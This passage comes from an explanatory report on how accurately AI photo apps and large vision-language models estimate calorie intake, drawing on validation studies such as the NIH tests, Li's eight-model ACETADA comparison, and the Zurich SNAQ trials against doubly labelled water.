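The apps overestimate total calories in some tests and underestimate them in others, so a dieter can't safely assume that the true figure is always higher than the one on the screen. epocrates advises doctors to treat the intake an app reports "as a floor", meaning that the patient probably ate more. This advice fits the NIH results but would be wrong for FoodLog Athl's students, the two patients with anorexia and the bibimbap. In the Sydney test, 15 of the 27 estimates for mixed dishes were too low and 12 were too high.

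### Do users fix the estimate?

Developers respond to results like these by saying that users can correct the app's mistakes. Lozano, Canty and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Validity of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Application to Identify Foods*, using Openfit, a fitness app that identified food from a short video. Openfit is no longer available, and its recognition software predates the models in today's apps, but people's ability to correct an estimate has probably changed much less.

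At the Pennington Biomedical Research Center in Louisiana, 24 adults each recorded two meals of roughly 400 to 800 kcal. A metabolic kitchen had weighed every item without telling them. The participants scanned the food, let the app estimate its energy, and then changed any food name or portion size that seemed wrong. A card next to each food gave its name because they hadn't cooked or chosen the meals.

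The corrections improved the food names much more than the calorie estimates. The app had identified 46% of the items exactly. After correction, 87% were exact and the rest were in the right food group. The meals averaged 577 kcal. The app's own estimate was 826 kcal, 43% too high, and the corrected estimate was 769 kcal, still 33% too high.

The table shows the average energy per item in each food group and explains most of this result.

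| Food group | Weighed (kcal) | App alone (kcal) | After correction (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugars, sweets and drinks | 78 | 314 | 66 |
| Fats, oils and salad dressings | 140 | 105 | 145 |
| Milk and milk products | 160 | 111 | 163 |
| Vegetables | 27 | 53 | 25 |
| Fruits | 86 | 88 | 104 |
| Meat, poultry and fish | 199 | 282 | 259 |
| Grain products | 170 | 173 | 332 |

Users fixed the errors that came from the app misidentifying food. A camera can't tell Coca-Cola from Diet Coke in a clear cup, and the app identified nothing in the drinks group exactly, but the participants knew what they had. Participants also corrected the fats almost perfectly on average. This supports the developers' argument, but these were fats people could see, such as butter and dressing. The study doesn't show whether users remember to add the oil they fried something in.

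The corrections did not reliably improve the estimated amounts. They barely improved the estimate for meat, and they nearly doubled the one for grain products, which had been almost exactly right. The main cause was wild rice. The app's estimate for it was 23% off, and after the participants corrected it, the error was 406%. They knew it was wild rice, so either they entered far too much of it or the app's database had a wrong value. Lozano and colleagues couldn't tell which, because nothing about the database was public. The corrected estimates were 192 kcal too high, and grain products account for about 130 kcal of that. Without that error, the corrected estimates would have been about 10% too high on average.

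When the researchers left out drinks, the app's average estimate was 16% too high before correction and 42% too high after it.

A few very large errors dominate the averages, so they slightly understate how well the participants did. The app alone was within 10% of the weighed energy for 8 of the 48 meals, and the corrected estimates were within 10% for 18. Within 25%, the counts were 19 and 27. The app's own estimates hardly tracked the true energy of the meals, and the corrected estimates tracked it somewhat better. Correcting the app helped, but even after people had checked every item, more than 60% of the meals were off by over 10%.

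Ordinary users would probably do worse than the participants, who had just been trained on the app, were in a paid study, and had been told to check the app's results. Of the 24 participants, 19 named the automatic scan as one of the easiest parts of the app and 15 named manual entry as one of the most difficult, so correcting the scan by hand brings back much of the work that photo apps are supposed to remove.

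Expert correction doesn't automatically solve the problem either. The dietitians who reviewed the FoodLog Athl records fixed only clear mistakes and did not re-estimate portions. This saved time but left the app's standard portions in place, and the total was still 9% too high.

User corrections might help more with the fat that the NIH researchers found missing. Someone who cooked a similar meal at home could enter two tablespoons of oil in the app and recover about 240 kcal, most of the average shortfall. But in a restaurant, where SnapCalorie's Wade Norris thinks a photo is most useful, the customer usually doesn't know how much oil the cook used.

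## Can an app be right on average and wrong for the user?

Epocrates reported that the four apps in the NIH test missed about a third of the calories. An app that misses that much is wrong for nearly everyone. An app whose overestimates and underestimates balance out is harder to judge, because a correct average is enough for some purposes but not others.

Researchers who survey what a country eats mostly need the average. Suppose an app has no bias, but its errors for single days have a standard deviation of 20%. Over 1,000 people, the random error in the average falls to $20/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.6%, which is excellent for a survey. A company could truthfully advertise that figure. But a dieter who wants to stop at 1,800 kcal today has only one estimate, for which one standard deviation is 360 kcal.

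Surveys already rely on methods like this. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* quotes figures from the Perth feeding trial described earlier, in which the online recall questionnaire Intake24 estimated energy intake at 102% of what people had eaten, on average. The standard deviation was 29 percentage points, so despite the accurate average, one person's result was a poor guide to what they had eaten that day.

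### Eight current models on 802 weighed meals

In that October 2026 paper, Xiaomeng Li tested how well eight general AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate what people ate. The photos come from ACETADA, the public collection of meals from the Perth trial, which has photos from before and after each meal. Coburn and colleagues explain that its energy values cover the food people ate, not the food served. In the 764 meals where Li could calculate the leftovers, participants left an average of 103 kcal.

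Li gave each model the photos in three ways:

- Before only. The model estimated everything on the plate from the first photo, and Li treated the answer as the energy eaten, as if the person had finished the meal.
- Subtraction. The model estimated each photo in a separate request, and Li subtracted the second answer from the first.
- Both photos. The model saw the two photos in one request and estimated how much energy the person had eaten.

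The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the average true energy, with the bias in brackets.

| Model | Before only | Subtraction | Both photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24.7% (−6.7%) | 36.5% (−33.5%) | 24.9% (−14.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.2% (+0.9%) | 25.1% (−18.4%) | 21.8% (−2.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1% (+21.7%) | 21.2% (+1.8%) | 20.5% (+9.0%) |
| GPT-6 luna | 23.9% (+4.3%) | 26.2% (−17.6%) | 21.0% (−6.1%) |
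| GPT-6.1 sol | 26.9% (+14.8%) | 23.7% (−10.7%) | 19.5% (+1.2%) |
| GPT-6 astra | 27.6% (+16.4%) | 22.5% (−7.7%) | 19.0% (+5.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.9% (+7.9%) | 18.5% (−8.1%) | 16.7% (−2.2%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.9% (+17.4%) | 21.2% (+2.7%) | 18.2% (+3.0%) |

None of the models had an error near 10%. With a single photo taken before eating, which is how people usually use these apps, the errors were 22% to 30%, or 152 to 205 kcal per meal. Models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had errors of 166 to 211 kcal on the same collection with a similarly plain prompt. AI models have improved a lot at most things since then, but hardly at this, partly because a photo of a full plate can't show how much the person will leave uneaten.

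Using a bigger model or more reasoning didn't help much either. Gemini 3.8 Flash had smaller errors than Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, with all three inputs. When Li raised the models' reasoning effort on 100 meals, Haiku's error fell by about four points and the other models' errors changed by less than one point.

The second photo helped most when people left food. Much of its benefit came from correcting for the food people typically leave, which Li could do without a second photo by multiplying each before-only estimate by 0.87, the average share eaten by the other participants. Showing the model both photos beat this shortcut by only 2 to 4 points, and it brought no gain for meals that people had mostly eaten.

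### Why subtraction failed for most models

Subtraction underestimated intake for six of the eight models. Li attributes this to the models not giving near-zero estimates for nearly empty trays. Li also summarises an earlier test by Shinichi Nakagawa and Akira Yamamoto, who found the same problem when they tested 26 vision-language models on the ACETADA photos. For trays with at most 5% of the energy left, the typical estimate for the second photo was still 39% to 83% of the estimate for the full tray, depending on the model. If a model estimates 700 kcal for the full tray and 39% of that for the empty one, subtraction gives 427 kcal for a meal the person finished. Nakagawa and Yamamoto concluded that nobody should calculate intake by subtraction.

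A plausible reason, given in *DietDelta* (Vinod, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), is that most food-recognition systems are trained on intact meals and do poorly on half-eaten, mixed leftovers.

This explains only part of Li's result. The difference between the before-only bias and the subtraction bias is roughly the average estimate for the second photo, which is between 100 and 185 kcal per meal, compared with 103 kcal of real leftovers. GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra estimated the full trays about right and overestimated the leftovers by 60 to 75 kcal, so Li's explanation fits them well. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash overestimated the leftovers by only about 30 and 7 kcal respectively, and most of their shortfall came from underestimating the full tray.

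The two exceptions, Opus and Argon, had little bias for different reasons. Argon's estimates for both photos were about right on average. Opus overestimated both by 35 to 40 kcal, so the errors mostly canceled out when one estimate was subtracted from the other.

It is a little harsh to say that subtraction failed, since it gave smaller errors than a single photo for five of the eight models. Showing the model both photos at once gave even smaller errors for all eight. The models estimated the share of a meal eaten quite well, with an average error of 5 to 8 percentage points. A share is easier to estimate than an amount because the unknown scale of the photos largely cancels out.

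### How two errors can add up to zero

With one photo, Sonnet (+0.9%) and GPT-6 luna (+4.3%) had almost no bias. A study that reported only this number would have ranked them first and second. Li splits the error into two parts:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{eaten} = (\text{estimate} - \text{served}) + (\text{served} - \text{eaten})$$

The second part is the uneaten food, which averaged 103 kcal per meal, so a model that judged the full tray perfectly would overestimate intake by that amount. Sonnet underestimated the full tray by 104 kcal, so its two parts sum to −1 kcal. For GPT-6 luna, the parts were −80 and +103 kcal, which sum to +23 kcal.

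Sonnet's average was right only because these participants left about as much food uneaten as its estimates had missed. Someone who always clears their plate has no leftovers to offset the error. If the error stayed at 104 kcal per meal, their log would be missing about 300 kcal a day over three meals.

With one photo, Haiku's estimate of a day's intake was 4.2% too low on average, close enough to pass Li's test for the average. With both photos, it was 12% too low and failed. The second photo let the model account for leftovers. Without it, the model had counted them as eaten, which partly offset its underestimate of the food.

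Errors also cancelled across meals and nutrients. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the smallest average error for a whole day, at −0.5%, but it overestimated breakfasts by 1.6% and lunches by 5.3% and underestimated dinners by 11.2%. A customer who photographs only restaurant dinners would get only the underestimates. Sonnet's estimates of daily energy were 0.6% too low on average, but its protein estimates were 24% too low and its carbohydrate estimates 14% too high. All eight models underestimated protein, which matters to anyone trying to eat enough of it.

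When Li asked for grams along with calories, GPT-6 astra's calorie estimates were only 1.6% too high, but its weight estimates were 19.5% too low. It must have overestimated the calories per gram or left out low-calorie food and drink.

### A single day for a single person

Li then added up the three meals of each complete feeding day. There were 148 such days from 101 people, and the median intake was 2,017 kcal. Before asking any model about a pair of photos, Li had required the average error to be within 10% and the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of single days, to be within 30%. The table shows the results with both photos.

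| Model | Average error for a day | Limits of agreement | Days within 191 kcal of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −12.0% | −53% to +29% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.6% | −41% to +40% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +12.0% | −25% to +49% | 43% |
| GPT-6 luna | −4.3% | −38% to +30% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 sol | +3.4% | −31% to +38% | 51% |
| GPT-6 astra | +7.6% | −27% to +42% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.5% | −28% to +27% | 57% |
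| Gemini 4 Argon | +4.5% | −25% to +34% | 55% |

Sonnet, GPT-6 luna, GPT-6.1 sol and the two Gemini models passed the first test. GPT-6 astra narrowly failed because the whole confidence interval had to lie within 10% and its upper end was 10.3%. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the second test, and it did so narrowly, since the uncertainty around each of its limits extended to 32%.

Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash are nearly tied on average, but a user would get less consistent estimates from Sonnet. On a 2,017 kcal day, Flash's limits run from about 1,450 to 2,560 kcal and Sonnet's from about 1,190 to 2,820. Even Flash could miss a 500 kcal deficit entirely or report one that didn't exist.

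Some of this scatter comes from the models' inconsistency. When Li sent the models the same photos twice, the two answers differed by 6% to 12% of the true energy on average.

All eight models also pulled their estimates towards a typical meal, so they tended to overestimate intake on days when people ate little and underestimate it on days when people ate a lot. When one day's intake was twice another's, the estimate was only about 1.7 to 1.8 times as high. An app that behaved like this would show a dieter less difference between a careful day and a binge than there was.

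It is tempting to think that a week of logging would fix the problem, but part of the error stays with the person. Li's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash imply a standard deviation of 11 points from day to day and about 8.4 points between people. Averaging over seven days shrinks only the first, so the limits for a weekly average would be roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{11^2}{7} + 8.4^2} \approx \pm 18\%$$

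or about 370 kcal a day for someone who eats 2,000. This is a rough figure, because more than half of the participants contributed only one day, and Li cautions that the limits describe single days.

Comparing one person's weeks should work better, because an error that is consistent for that person affects both weeks alike. By the same calculation, the difference between two weekly averages would be uncertain by about 12%. An app could then detect that someone was eating a quarter less, but not 5% less. This assumes that they still eat the same kinds of meals, which many diets change.

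### How much weight the study can bear

Li is co-founder and chief technology officer of Link Heart Limited, which develops nutrition software and paid for the study. That is a reason for caution, but the results don't make photo-based estimates look good, and Li published the code and every model's answers so that others can check the results.

Li also chose the two limits, and neither is a clinical standard. In the best recall method in the Perth trial, trained analysts worked from participants' photos, and their estimates ranged from about −28% to +31%, which is close to the 30% limit. So Gemini 3.8 Flash had about the same scatter as trained people, although the two results come from different days, and Li doesn't treat them as a comparison.

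Li set the limits before choosing the exact test for the average, and added the two Gemini models after seeing results for the other six. A written rule fixed in advance how to choose and test the added models, but the only model to pass both tests was one of them. With eight models and such a narrow pass, another set of meals could easily lead to a different model passing, or none.

Chen, Chang and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict in *Customized multimodal Diabot-GPT-4o enhances accuracy of image-based dietary assessments*, published in December 2025. They tested Diabot, the customised GPT-4o mentioned earlier, and the ordinary GPT-4o, each with and without the names of the foods, on 714 photos from the 57 trainees. They judged the energy estimates of all four versions accurate, using equivalence tests with bounds between 10% and 20%.

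A 20% bound would allow an average error of 400 kcal on a 2,000 kcal day. The study also reports a 14% coefficient of variation for energy. If that describes the spread of individual errors, the limits would be about ±27%, almost the same as for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two studies may therefore have similar results and differ mainly in which figures they describe as "accurate".

Customisation did improve recognition. From the photos alone, Diabot identified 74% of the foods and the ordinary model 59%. But Chen and colleagues also found omitted foods, invented foods and made-up quantities. They consider expert oversight essential, and a customer with an app doesn't have a dietitian checking the log.

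### Can a constant correction repair the error?

An app's maker can remove a bias by adding a fixed number to every estimate. But this shifts every error by the same amount, so the limits of agreement stay as far apart as before.

Multiplying every estimate by a constant can correct the average error but widen the limits around it. Haiku with subtraction underestimated daily totals by 33% on average, with limits of −62% and −4%. Multiplying its estimates by 1.49 would bring the average error to zero, but the limits would become −43% and +43%. The customer's app, which almost always underestimated, could then be far off in either direction.

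Li tried a somewhat better correction with two constants, one to shift the estimates and one to stretch or compress them. Li fitted both on 20 weighed meals from other participants and averaged the results of 200 random draws. Opus's average error for a day fell from +12.1% to +0.5%, and GPT-6 astra's went from +7.7% to −1.1%. Their limits narrowed slightly, by seven and four points, but Haiku's widened by nine. The error per meal rose slightly for seven of the eight models, and the share of GPT-6.1 sol's days within 191 kcal of the truth fell from 51% to 41%. The correction succeeded by the measure an advertiser would choose, but it would have left many users worse off.

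Prompts can also act as a correction. In *A Japanese-Dietitian Prompt Systematically Shifts Portion Estimates in LLM-Based Nutrient Estimation*, Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026) told six older models to act as Japanese dietitians who knew ordinary Japanese portions. Over 2,159 photos, this lowered the estimates by an average of 25 kcal and moved the median estimate from 8% too high to almost exactly right. But the errors varied about as much as before, with a standard deviation of 174 to 186 kcal across all the roles tested, against 181 kcal with no role.

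The prompt also helped only where it corrected an error the models were already making. It made estimates more accurate for small Japanese cafeteria dishes, which the models had overestimated, but not for US meals. Nakagawa and Yamamoto point out that in real use nobody knows whether the estimate for a given photo is too high or too low, because nobody has weighed the food. They advise against using such a prompt without first testing it on labelled meals of the same kind.

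A correction fitted to one person could help more, since part of the error is consistent for each person. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a perfect personal correction would remove the 8.4 points of variation between people but leave the 11 points of day-to-day variation, so the limits for a single day would still be about ±22%. For Sonnet they would be about ±36%. Fitting the correction would also require the user to weigh their food for a while, which the app is meant to make unnecessary.

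The remaining scatter comes from differences between meals, such as a deeper bowl or a richer sauce, and only more information about the particular meal can reduce it. In *DietDelta*, a model that Vinod and colleagues trained on photo pairs from the same trial was off by 14% on the grams eaten, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when given a list of the foods, was off by about 39%. Training on weighed food from the same kitchen helps on that kitchen's meals.

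### Too high on some meals, too low on others

With one photo, seven of Li's eight models overestimated what people ate, while all four apps in the NIH test underestimated it. These results are less contradictory than they look.

Li's figures measure error against the food eaten, while the NIH figures measure it against the whole meal in the photo. Compared with the food served, Li's models ranged from 156 kcal too low to 38 kcal too high, or very roughly −20% to +5%. Most of the overestimation came from counting leftovers.

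Meal size probably also contributed. *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs* found that ChatGPT-4 estimated the weight of small meals well but underestimated medium and large ones. According to Li, the three models in *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* also underestimated by more as portions grew. This second study is better evidence that size itself matters, because it kept the plate, cutlery and camera angle the same.

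But meal size can't explain the whole underestimate. The NIH meals averaged 918 kcal and the ACETADA meals about 690 kcal. If the estimates from Li's models kept falling at the same rate, relative to the true calories, as meals got larger, the size of the NIH meals would lower them by only 4 to 9 percentage points. The apps' estimates were 27% to 38% too low.

Fat is more likely to explain the rest. The apps in the NIH study underestimated fat by about 30 g per meal, whereas six of Li's eight models overestimated it on average and one was almost exactly right. Models that assume a typical amount of fat would do reasonably well on ordinary meals and badly on the ketogenic ones in the NIH study. The instructions and food databases that the apps add to their underlying models may also contribute.

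These studies can't show how much each cause contributed. Nakagawa and Yamamoto ran the same six models on two sets of photos and found overestimates on the Japanese dishes and underestimates on the larger US meals, so the direction of the error can change even when the model stays the same. But they warn that the sets also differ in cuisine, tableware and framing. The Perth and NIH meals differ in at least as many ways, and the software was different too. Running the four apps on the ACETADA photos, which are free for non-commercial research, would show whether the meals or the apps caused the difference.

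## Do results carry over to other photos, other people and daily life?

An app's measured error on a set of weighed meals may not hold for a customer's meals. The customer may eat a different cuisine, hold the phone at a different height, weigh much more than the people in the study, or remember the app only after eating. Researchers have studied each of these differences, though mostly with different tools.

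### Other photos

In *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (October 2026), Yongsheng Lian of the University of Louisville trained a model on one collection of food photos and tested it on three others. Lian trained DINOv2, a general image-recognition network from Meta, on 2,253 weighed Nutrition5k dishes to predict a dish's weight from one overhead photo. On 502 other Nutrition5k dishes, the model was off by 24.8 g on average, about 12% of the average dish's weight. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model that Lian didn't train on weighed food, was off by 60.3 g.

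The other collections were the US National Cancer Institute's studio photos of single foods, photos of whole foods next to a coin, and laboratory photos of Central Asian meals, many showing trays with several items. The table gives the mean absolute error in grams. The last column shows the error if every photo is assigned the same typical weight.

| Photos | Trained model | Qwen3-VL | GPT-6 luna | Same guess every time |
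|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k | 24.8 | 60.3 | 56.5 | 116.4 |
| Studio portions | 67.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 121.2 |
| Whole foods with a coin | 44.7 | 40.5 | 37.3 | 69.2 |
| Central Asian meals | 467.5 | 248.5 | 225.6 | 373.3 |

The trained model lost its lead on photos from outside Nutrition5k. On the studio portions and the whole foods, its error was too close to Qwen's to tell which was lower. On the Central Asian meals, it did worse than the constant guess.

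The camera's position explains much of that failure, since the model had learned to estimate grams from photos taken by one fixed overhead camera. The Central Asian photos show trays from further away and often from the side, and the model typically predicted 14% of their true weight. Lian used the coins to measure how wide a scene each photo covered. The trained model's estimates for the same object fell as the scene got wider, while Qwen's didn't change.

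The studio photos are overhead shots like Nutrition5k's, so the model's errors on them seem to have come mainly from food density. It underestimated white rice by almost two thirds, but predicted nearly four times the true weight for saltine crackers and almost seven times for a breakfast cereal. These errors offset each other, so the typical estimate was only 4% too low. An advertisement that quoted only this figure would make the model look more accurate than it was. Counting the pixels that weren't white plate ranked portions by size as well as the model did.

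Nothing in the output indicated these errors. Lian gave each estimate a range, set to contain the true weight for 90% of Nutrition5k dishes. The ranges contained the true weight for 32% of the studio portions, 49% of the whole foods and 1% of the Central Asian meals. Qwen's own confidence scores, which Lian prompted it to give as the probability that each estimate was within 50 g, were also unreliable. They averaged 74% for the Central Asian meals, but 19% of the estimates were that close. A confidence score in an app therefore means little unless the developer has checked it on ordinary phone photos.

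A larger version of DINOv2 didn't reduce these errors, but training on photos from the new setting did, even when they showed different foods. Training on other studio photos cut the error on the studio portions from 67.9 to 42.0 g, and training on other Central Asian trays cut the error on those meals from 467.5 to 161.7 g. One labelled photo of the same food cut the studio error further, to 28.3 g. But each food's studio photos share a plate, a camera and lighting, so a customer who weighed and photographed their usual breakfast once would probably see a smaller improvement.

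Lian also found that a developer can get a flattering figure by accident. The Nutrition5k team often photographed a plate several times as they added food to it, so picking test dishes at random leaves near-copies of them in the training data. In Lian's random test set, 84% of the dishes had a near-copy in the training set, and the error was 19.7 g instead of 24.8 g. Nutrition5k's official test set avoids this problem, so Google's published result isn't affected. A company that randomly split its own users' photos could easily make the mistake, since many people eat the same breakfast every morning.

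Some features of the test put the trained model at a disadvantage. The studio photos were thumbnails of 160 by 160 pixels, the food weights came from standard portion tables instead of a scale, and the software squeezed every photo into one fixed shape. Lian also tested a research model, not a product. Apps built on general models should behave more like Qwen, which was worse on Nutrition5k but less sensitive to the camera. A specialised model like the one SnapCalorie started from could lose more accuracy, unless the company has since trained it on ordinary phone photos.

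### Other people

The two Zurich studies of SNAQ show how the same app performed in 30 women of normal weight and 20 with obesity. Serra and colleagues recruited both groups over roughly the same years. The table gives daily averages. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

| | Normal weight (2023) | Obesity (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Average body mass index | 21.6 | 39.3 |
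| Energy spent | 2,235 kcal | 3,004 kcal |
| SNAQ's estimate | 1,906 kcal | 2,187 kcal |
| SNAQ's bias | −330 kcal (−13%) | −817 kcal (−25%) |
| SNAQ's limits of agreement | −1,504 to +845 kcal | −3,707 to +2,073 kcal |
| 24-hour recall's bias | −543 kcal (−23%) | −1,480 kcal (−50%) |
| 24-hour recall's limits of agreement | −1,803 to +717 kcal | −2,725 to −234 kcal |

The percentages are averages of each woman's own percentage error, so they differ slightly from the bias divided by the average energy spent.

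The 2026 paper's summary table gives SNAQ's limits of agreement as −1,507 to −127 kcal, but those numbers are the confidence interval of the bias, which describes the uncertainty in the average error. A reader who took them as limits of agreement would wrongly conclude that SNAQ almost never overestimates and is rarely off by more than 1,500 kcal. The actual limits, given in the paper's detailed results, are four times as wide.

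The larger bias in women with obesity could easily be due to chance. The two biases differ by 488 kcal, but because the samples are small, the standard error of that difference is about 350 kcal. The difference in spread is less likely to be due to chance. Individual errors had a standard deviation of 599 kcal in the first study and 1,475 kcal in the second.

SNAQ's estimates also varied too much from day to day. Researchers often assume that a woman's daily intake varies by about 26% around her own average. SNAQ's estimates varied by 43% in the women of normal weight and by 88% in the women with obesity. No published figure exists for real variation in women with obesity, but their eating would have to be extremely erratic to explain 88%. Incomplete records and misjudged portions are a likelier cause, and they help explain why the group's reliability coefficient, one of nine measures of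 validity, fell to zero.

In neither group did women who burned more energy reliably get higher estimates. The correlation between SNAQ's estimates and energy spent was 0.27 in the first study and about 0.01 in the second. (The papers label these figures R², but some of the others in the same list are negative, which the square of a correlation can't be.)

If the shortfall really was larger in women with obesity, two plausible reasons are that photo software tends to underestimate large portions and that people with a higher body mass index tend to leave more out of all kinds of food records. The 24-hour recall involves no camera, yet its shortfall also doubled between the studies, which suggests that the software wasn't the only cause. Serra and colleagues say their data can't explain the difference. They excluded people with diabetes from both studies, so the results provide little evidence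 about the people who may depend most on such estimates.

### Meals nobody photographed

Doubly labelled water can't separate the software's errors from the user's, and a little algebra shows why. Let $A$ be the app's total, $P$ the true energy in the food the user photographed and $M$ the energy in the food they didn't. If the user's weight is stable, the energy they burn is $B = P + M$, so

$$A - B = (A - P) - M$$

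The first term on the right is the software's error, and $M$ is what the user left out. The app gives $A$ and the urine samples give $B$, but neither measures $P$ or $M$.

The average woman in the 2023 study burned 2,235 kcal a day, but SNAQ recorded 1,906, about 330 kcal less. She could have forgotten to record a 330 kcal snack while the software estimated everything else correctly. She could also have photographed everything while the software estimated 15% too low, or left out 600 kcal while it overestimated the rest by about 17%. Each case calls for a different remedy. In the last one, a more accurate model would make the total worse, because the overestimate was making up for part of the missing food.

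Comparing results for the same method with and without missing meals is one way to judge the size of $M$. In the Remote Food Photography Method, people photograph their food and trained staff estimate the portions from the photos. *The Remote Food Photography Method Is Valid for Assessing Dietary Intake* (2026) tested this on 20 football players in Italy's top league, who served themselves at their club's canteen after training. The researchers weighed and photographed the plates. The energy estimates were 17 kcal too high on average, with limits of agreement from −160 to +195 kcal.

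In daily life, the same method has usually underestimated calorie intake. *Mobile Ecological Momentary Diet Assessment Methods for Behavioral Research*, a 2018 review, describes two tests against doubly labelled water. The method underestimated intake by 152 kcal a day in adults with overweight or obesity, which wasn't statistically significant, and by 222 kcal, or about 16%, in preschool children, whose caregivers kept the records. Serra and colleagues report that it underestimated intake by 36% in pregnant women with obesity in the study by Most and colleagues.

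Staff who estimate canteen plates almost correctly on average probably don't misjudge other people's plates by a third, so food that people didn't photograph is the most likely cause of much of that shortfall. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a club canteen serves food that is easier to identify than a week of home cooking, and the people in these studies had little in common.

The recall questionnaire Intake24 also did worse outside a feeding trial. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average in the Perth feeding trial but 25% too low in daily life, according to a study cited in the New Zealand pilot, *An automated image-based dietary assessment application*. People in a feeding trial eat the meals researchers give them, so they have fewer snacks to forget to report.

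The app in the New Zealand pilot uses recognition software from Passio, whose food database also supplies MyFitnessPal. The user points the camera at the food, picks the right item from a list of suggestions and sets the portion with a slider, so the software doesn't estimate portions, which is one of the main sources of error in other apps. Energy intake recorded with the app was still about 15% below the energy people spent, and the confidence interval for the shortfall ran from 147 to 720 kcal a day.

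Participants often forgot to photograph food before eating it, and ten of the 29 said they most disliked being unable to add it afterwards. Twelve most disliked the food database, which often had no exact match, and eight complained about wrong recognition. Some of the shortfall may reflect participants actually eating less, since they came from a diet trial in which people lost a modest amount of weight. The pilot was also small, and only 19 people completed every part.

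Reminders help people remember to record their meals. In an earlier randomised trial by members of the same New Zealand team, *Tailored Prompting to Improve Adherence to Image-Based Dietary Assessment* (2024), each participant tried different kinds of text reminder. Records were more complete with any reminder than with none, and most complete when the reminders matched the person's usual mealtimes. But the women in both Zurich studies already had mealtime reminders, and SNAQ's totals were still too low. Customers who turn off notifications will probably leave out more of what they eat.

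The Zurich results also suggest that the software adds errors of its own. SNAQ's percentage errors had a standard deviation of 51 points, compared with about 15 points in a similar-sized study by Most and colleagues, where people judged the photos. Serra and colleagues take this as a sign that full automation makes estimates less stable, which is plausible, though the two studies used different participants. The human raters underestimated by more on average than SNAQ did (36% against 25%), so replacing the software with people would not have corrected the average underestimate.

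A study could separate the two kinds of error, missed meals and wrong estimates, by collecting more data. If participants also wore a small camera that took pictures automatically, researchers could find the meals missing from the app. Trained staff could also re-estimate the photographed meals if the app kept the photos, which the New Zealand app didn't.

### Compared with what?

In both Zurich studies, SNAQ's average was closer to the energy women spent than the 24-hour recall's was. This favours the developers, who argue that an app should be judged against what people would otherwise use. In women of normal weight, the app also did better for individuals. From the averages that Serra and colleagues report, the mean absolute error works out at about 540 kcal a day for SNAQ and 720 for the recall. (They count four women whose intake SNAQ overestimated and 26 whose intake it underestimated,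 but their averages only add up if the numbers were eight and 22. For the recall, they add up with four and 26.)

For the women with obesity, the app's advantage came almost entirely from errors cancelling. SNAQ's overestimates averaged 2,072 kcal a day and its underestimates 1,327. Those figures are consistent with a bias of −817 only if SNAQ overestimated for three women and underestimated for 17. The recall was too low for everyone. The mean absolute errors are then almost the same:

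$$\text{SNAQ: } \frac{3 \times 2072 + 17 \times 1327}{20} \approx 1{,}439 \text{ kcal} \qquad \text{Recall: } 1{,}480 \text{ kcal}$$

SNAQ's average was 662 kcal closer to the true value than the recall's, but its estimate for the typical woman was only about 40 kcal closer. Serra and colleagues also conclude that the closer average reflects a few large overestimates and not real accuracy. The recall's errors were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 636 kcal against SNAQ's 1,475. A dietitian who knows that a recall is nearly always far too low can allow for that, but can't tell from a SNAQ total of 3,500 kcal whether the patient ate that much or the app doubled the calories in a dinner.

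The recall was probably at a disadvantage, however. It covered one day, while the app covered seven, and that day came before the week in which the researchers measured energy expenditure. According to the 2026 paper, the women also fasted for 16 hours before staff weighed them. If they came in the morning, as the women in the 2023 study did, the fast would have started the previous afternoon, and many would have skipped dinner on the day they were asked to recall. That could explain part of the 50% shortfall.

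Accuracy aside, the app needs no trained interviewer and can cover a week without relying on anyone's memory. For a researcher who wants a rough group average, a tool that is 25% too low is better than one that is 50% too low. But the confidence interval for SNAQ's bias ran from −1,507 to −127 kcal, so another 20 women could give a very different average.

Even the agreement between app and recall in the New Zealand pilot was loose. The app's estimates were 187 kcal a day higher than the recall's (confidence interval 209 kcal lower to 583 kcal higher). Participants completed one of the two recalls on the last day of logging, so using the app that day may have refreshed their memory and brought the two totals closer together.

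Older studies also found that tools can agree with each other and still underestimate intake. *Validity of Dietary Assessment Methods* (Burrows, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 59 studies that compared what 6,298 adults reported eating with doubly labelled water. Most of the studies found significant underreporting, including 16 that used some form of technology, and few found overreporting. A 2020 meta-analysis combined 13 studies of photo-based methods with 606 participants. The photo-based estimates averaged 448 kcal a day below doubly labelled water but didn't differ significantly from recalls and food records. The results against doubly labelled water varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so 448 kcal is a poor prediction for any particular tool. Longer studies also found larger shortfalls against food records, which is a bad sign for an app that people are supposed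 to use for months.

A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its app is as accurate as the interview method dietitians use, even if the app missed almost 1,500 kcal a day, as that method did in the 2026 study.

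## How much harm does the error do?

The harm done by a wrong calorie count depends on what the user does with it. A dieter may lose a few weeks to a bad estimate, but someone with type 1 diabetes may inject insulin based on it. Developers could accept all the error figures so far and still argue that the errors are harmless, but that argument is weaker for the person with diabetes than for the dieter.

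### Losing weight

Suppose a man burns 2,500 kcal a day and wants to eat 500 kcal less. He photographs his three meals and stops eating when the app shows 2,000 kcal. If the app underestimates each meal by 250 to 345 kcal, as apps did on average in the NIH test, he has actually eaten 2,750 to 3,035 kcal. He gains 0.2 to 0.5 kg a week instead of losing about 0.45 kg.

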